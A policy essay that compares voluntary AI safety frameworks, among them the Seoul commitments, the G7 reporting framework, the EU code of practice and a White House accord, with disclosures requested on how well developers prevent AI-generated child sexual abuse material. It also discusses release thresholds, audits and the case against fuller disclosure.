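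Open models also have benefits, including for child safety. Small companies and universities can use them without paying a large developer, and outsiders can examine them without the developer's permission. An authorised tester in Britain could check whether an open model produces CSAM even if the developer refused to cooperate. A rule that made developers liable for everything anyone did with their weights would probably end open releases by companies that obey the law. Offenders would keep the models they already have, and might get new ones from developers in countries that don't enforce such a rule.

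## How do the requested disclosures compare with voluntary frameworks?

No voluntary framework that AI developers have signed commits them to publishing how often their models or filters fail to stop CSAM. The Safety by Design principles and the Tech Coalition's framework address child sexual abuse but let companies choose nearly all the figures they report. Four broader frameworks have stronger mechanisms, such as risk thresholds and outside audits, but are aimed mainly at biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar dangers.

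### What the general frameworks cover

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Others had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework for "severe risks", with thresholds for the risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

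The Seoul text doesn't mention children or sexual abuse. The signatories didn't define "severe", so a company could set a threshold for CSAM. But a UK government announcement from the same summit gives biological and chemical weapons as its examples, and the frameworks companies later published are mostly about such weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The commitments also apply only to highly capable general-purpose AI, so they may not cover a specialised image generator, however realistic its pictures are.

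The G7 reporting framework grew out of a code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 governments published in 2023. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has collected and published companies' answers to a common questionnaire. The code mentions protecting children, but as a priority for research. The questions are open-ended, so a company can describe its work against CSAM in detail, in one sentence or not at all. In the December 2025 letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, four senators described the Seoul and G7 commitments as promises of transparency about national security risks. That description is slightly too narrow for the G7 code, which also covers privacy and bias, but it fairly reflects what companies emphasise.

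The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to covering CSAM. It is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way to show compliance with binding parts of the AI Act. Companies that follow it fill in a documentation form, which SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* describes as a single place for the necessary information about a model. The form covers how they looked for unsuitable training data, including CSAM. Regulators can ask for the answers, but the public doesn't see them.

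The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake et al., 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. CSAM appears only in an appendix, among examples of other risks to consider, and each company decides whether it is a "systemic" risk for its model.

If a risk counts as systemic, a signatory has to send the European Commission's AI Office a report before release that covers its risk analysis, its safeguards and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Independent evaluators also have to test the model unless the company can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that the model is "similarly safe" to a model that already complies, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose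 AI Code of Practice*. Companies also have to report serious incidents. The law firm BCLP lists deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. CSAM would fit better under the 15-day deadline for serious harm to health and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the safety chapter may shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. If it does, it is a pity that the drafters left CSAM off the list of risks that everyone must assess.

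The newest framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour
- an internal team that checks the controls
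- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports

The White House accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems as examples of risks. A company could add child safety but is not obliged to. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the six signatories already had some of the accord's measures in place.

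The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the deadlines requires publishing what they find. Trump called the accord morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls to keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", so the first audits will probably focus on hacking.

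xAI's record shows how little these general promises may do for children. By the time people were asking Grok to undress children in photographs, xAI had signed the Seoul commitments and the safety chapter of the EU code. It had not signed the Safety by Design principles.

### The frameworks side by side

The "requests" column combines what officials and researchers have asked for, so no single letter or paper contains all of it.

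| | Requests | Safety by Design | Tech Coalition | Seoul | G7 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether and how the developer checked for CSAM | Check and clean the data | Not covered | Not covered | General description | CSAM checks, described to regulators on request | Not covered |
| Test results | Results of child-safety tests | Test models; try to publish a child-safety section | Not covered | Severe risks only | General description | Report to AI Office, if the risk is systemic | Internal monitoring |
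| Safeguard performance | Error rates of filters and classifiers | Keep safeguards effective | Figures the company chooses | Severe risks only | General description | Report to AI Office, if the risk is systemic | Internal team checks controls |
| Incidents and reports | What went wrong and what the company reported | Report confirmed CSAM found in training data | Figures the company chooses | Encourage outsiders to report flaws | How the company handles incidents | Serious incidents, to AI Office | Board committee oversees fixes |
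| Outside checks | Independent tests and audits | None | None | Explain whether outsiders take part | Describe any outside testing | Independent evaluators, with exemptions | External auditor |
| Publication schedule | At release, with updates | Regular progress reports | No binding date | Framework by February 2025, then updates | Yearly updates expected | Report before release; limited public summary | None |
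| Consequence of failure | None for letters; possible fines for ignoring regulators' orders | None | None | None beyond the company's own promise not to release | None | Possible fines under the AI Act | None |

The requested disclosures differ most from the voluntary frameworks on test results and safeguard performance. A company can keep its Safety by Design promises to test its models and maintain its filters without publishing any figures. EU signatories may have to give regulators detailed results, but only if they decide that CSAM is a systemic risk. No framework commits anyone to publishing a classifier's recall or to letting a vetted institution test directly whether a model can produce CSAM.

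Unlike the general frameworks, the two frameworks about child abuse include no outside checks. An auditor could therefore soon be checking a developer's defences against hackers while nobody checks what the developer tells Thorn.

The gap is narrower for training data. Besides the EU code's confidential form, the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content that describes in general terms how they removed illegal material. This provides some of the disclosure that Kale and colleagues want. A developer could still write that it "uses classifiers" and omit how many files it checked and how many illegal ones it found.

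Companies have also failed to deliver some of what they promised. The Safety by Design signatories have published no joint progress report covering the period after April 2025. Google's model cards for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 reported no child-safety evaluation, and Mistral had not added a child-safety section to its documentation when it responded to Thorn. Neither Google nor Mistral has clearly broken its promise, because the companies promised only to "endeavor" to provide such a section.

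Thorn's survey asked for figures as well as descriptions, and companies could decline to answer. Mistral chose not to disclose how well its training-data classifiers perform, according to Portnoff and Simpson.

It is too early to say whether the six companies will keep the promises in the White House accord, since the first deadline is a few weeks away.

### Would frontier safety methods work for child safety?

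#### Thresholds

Thresholds for biological weapons usually describe a capability, such as giving a novice serious help with making a dangerous pathogen, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards before release. A capability threshold would do little against CSAM because almost any image generator that can depict both children and nudity would already meet it. A threshold for the finished product's failure rate would be more useful.

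Suppose a company promises to release an image generator only if, in tests using lawful proxy concepts, fewer than one in 10,000 prompts about children gets a forbidden image past every filter. To be 95% confident that it had met this threshold, the company would need about 30,000 independent tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one. OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 used 3,112 prompts covering all kinds of harmful content. Even with no failures, that many prompts would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 1,000, at the same level of confidence.

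For text, a company could base a release threshold on scores it already publishes. If OpenAI had promised not to release a ChatGPT model that scored below 0.95 for "Sexual/minors", the May update of GPT-5.5 Instant would have passed with 0.991, but the June update (0.939) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.922) would have failed. OpenAI would have had to improve those models, delay them or explain publicly why it was releasing them anyway. The 0.95 threshold is arbitrary, and the test consists of unusually hard cases. Still, an arbitrary threshold set in advance is better than an unexplained fall in the score.

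A classifier's threshold should apply to each group of children separately, because an average can hide serious failures. For example, if a test set of 1,000 abuse images includes 100 of Black children, a classifier that catches 61 of those 100 and 87% of the rest has an overall recall of 84.4%. It would meet an 80% threshold while missing 39% of the images of Black children. OpenAI's actual classifier has a gap of about this size between groups.

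#### Reports and audits

A report to regulators before release, like the one in the EU code, would matter most for open-weight models, which a developer can't recall. The developer would have to show that it had screened the training data and run proxy tests while it could still fix what it found.

An outside auditor could repeat text-only tests, inspect the records of hash matching, and check a company's published totals against its logs, all without seeing any abuse material. An auditor could also have randomly picked 300 of the files flagged in Amazon's training data and asked Amazon's reviewers or a hotline to look at them. Only about one would have been CSAM. That check would have taken a few days at most and could have exposed the problem before Amazon sent NCMEC a million false alarms.

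Auditors need a standard to work from. Deutscher mentions one that the startup AIUC has released for AI safety in general. For child safety, the recommended practice that Thorn's working group has drafted at IEEE could serve the same purpose. The other weakness is that under the White House accord, companies hire their own auditors and can choose undemanding ones. A regulator or hotline could at least approve the auditor and set the questions.

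#### Where the comparison breaks down

Outside evaluators can test whether a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon without anyone making the weapon. Testing an image generator for CSAM as directly could produce CSAM, so evaluators need legal permission, which Britain's new testing defence may give them.

Frontier frameworks also try to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened, so companies rely heavily on forecasts. But people already misuse AI to abuse children every day, so child safety is easier to measure in one respect: a company can watch what happens in its own product. It could then set a threshold that applies after release. For instance, it could promise to switch off image editing if reviewers confirm more than a certain number of abusive outputs per million edits. Under that rule, xAI might have switched off Grok's image editing within a day or two.

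Some frontier frameworks let companies consider how much a model adds to what people can already do. That is reasonable for knowledge about pathogens, since a model that repeats facts found in a library may not increase the danger. It would be a bad rule for CSAM, because each new picture of a real child harms that child even if existing open models can already make such pictures, and a company could point to those models to excuse nearly any release.

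A company might also be reluctant to announce any threshold, because it would seem to accept some amount of CSAM. I think this is mostly a problem of presentation. The threshold would determine when a product is too dangerous to release, and the company would still have to report and fix every failure it found. All current products have some failure rate, whether or not the developer publishes it.

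Kale and colleagues acknowledge the view that AI safety research should concentrate on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, but recommend working on both those risks and child sexual abuse. The four senators wrote in their letter that companies that struggle with "relatively well-understood risks" may also struggle with more complex ones. This argument has limits, since resisting a determined offender and preventing a pandemic require different expertise. But the testing, monitoring and auditing have much in common, and outsiders have little reason to trust a company's account of harder problems if it can't say how often its filters miss abuse images.

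### The case against fuller disclosure

The most serious worry is that published results could lead offenders to the weakest models. A company can reduce this risk by publishing the number of prompts, the number of failures and the model version, while keeping the prompts and successful attacks secret. If a company finds a serious weakness in a hosted model, it can fix the weakness before publishing the results, as software companies commonly do with security flaws.

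This doesn't work for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so in that case I would accept a confidential warning to hotlines and hosting sites instead of a public score. The exception should cover only models already released, because a developer that gets a bad result before release can hold the model back.

Companies also fear that disclosure will bring criticism and lawsuits, which Rodriguez and colleagues call a major obstacle to transparency. The fear is reasonable, because a prosecutor could cite a published failure rate as proof that the company knew its safeguards were imperfect. But a company that publishes a 2% failure rate and then halves it has good evidence that it took the risk seriously. Hiding the result may not help much, since a court can order the company to hand over its internal tests.

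Lawyers may advise companies not to run the tests at all. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring the tests and limiting how plaintiffs may use the published results. US federal courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a shop fixes a broken stair after a customer falls, the customer generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Protection for child-safety results shouldn't extend to a company that found a serious failure and didn't fix it.

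Criticism can also be useful. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research showing that greater transparency reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. That may not carry over completely to CSAM classifiers, whose developers can't just collect more data. But OpenAI and NCMEC can now look for the cause of the gap in OpenAI's classifier, and customers know to compensate for it in the meantime.

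Vague statements, which Kale and colleagues expect from disclosure rules without clear standards, are already common under the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's answer to Thorn that it "takes steps" to remove CSAM from training data could describe almost any amount of work. The remedy is to ask for numbers. A useful statement could be as short as this invented one:

> In March we tested version 4 with 5,000 prompts seeking sexual content about children. The model produced disallowed text 100 times. Our filters stopped 94 of those replies.

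A reader can calculate that 0.12% of the attempts got through and that, given sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 0.26%. Nothing in the statement would help an offender write a prompt.

Companies that report numbers may optimise for the test. If a regulator fixed a set of prompts in 2027, developers would soon train their models to refuse them, and offenders would move on to others. The regulator should therefore specify what companies must report and let a vetted body keep changing the prompts. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund institutions such as NIST, the US standards agency, to support public benchmarks for safety technology. NIST or a similar body could oversee the changes to the prompts.

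Changing a test makes it harder to compare results from different years, but testers can get round this by running the old and new prompts on the same model whenever they introduce new ones. Suppose that model fails 2% of the old prompts and 5% of the new ones. If its successor fails 4% of the new prompts, the successor performs better, even though the published failure rate has doubled from 2% to 4%.

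Much of the remaining detail could go to vetted bodies in confidence. The Seoul signatories already promise to share with trusted actors, including their home governments, what they can't safely publish. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) gives specific examples of what could be shared, including which outside groups will test a model, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they will get. For child safety, these details would help a regulator distinguish a thorough test from a two-day one commissioned for appearances. Companies could also share the prompts that defeated their filters, so that the vetted bodies could check whether other companies had the same weakness.

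Confidential reporting does little for the public if nothing from the reports is ever published. That may happen with the answers about companion chatbots that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered companies to provide in 2025. The vetted body should at least publish which companies reported, whether their public figures matched the confidential ones, and which questions they failed to answer. Australia's eSafety Commissioner already does some of this.
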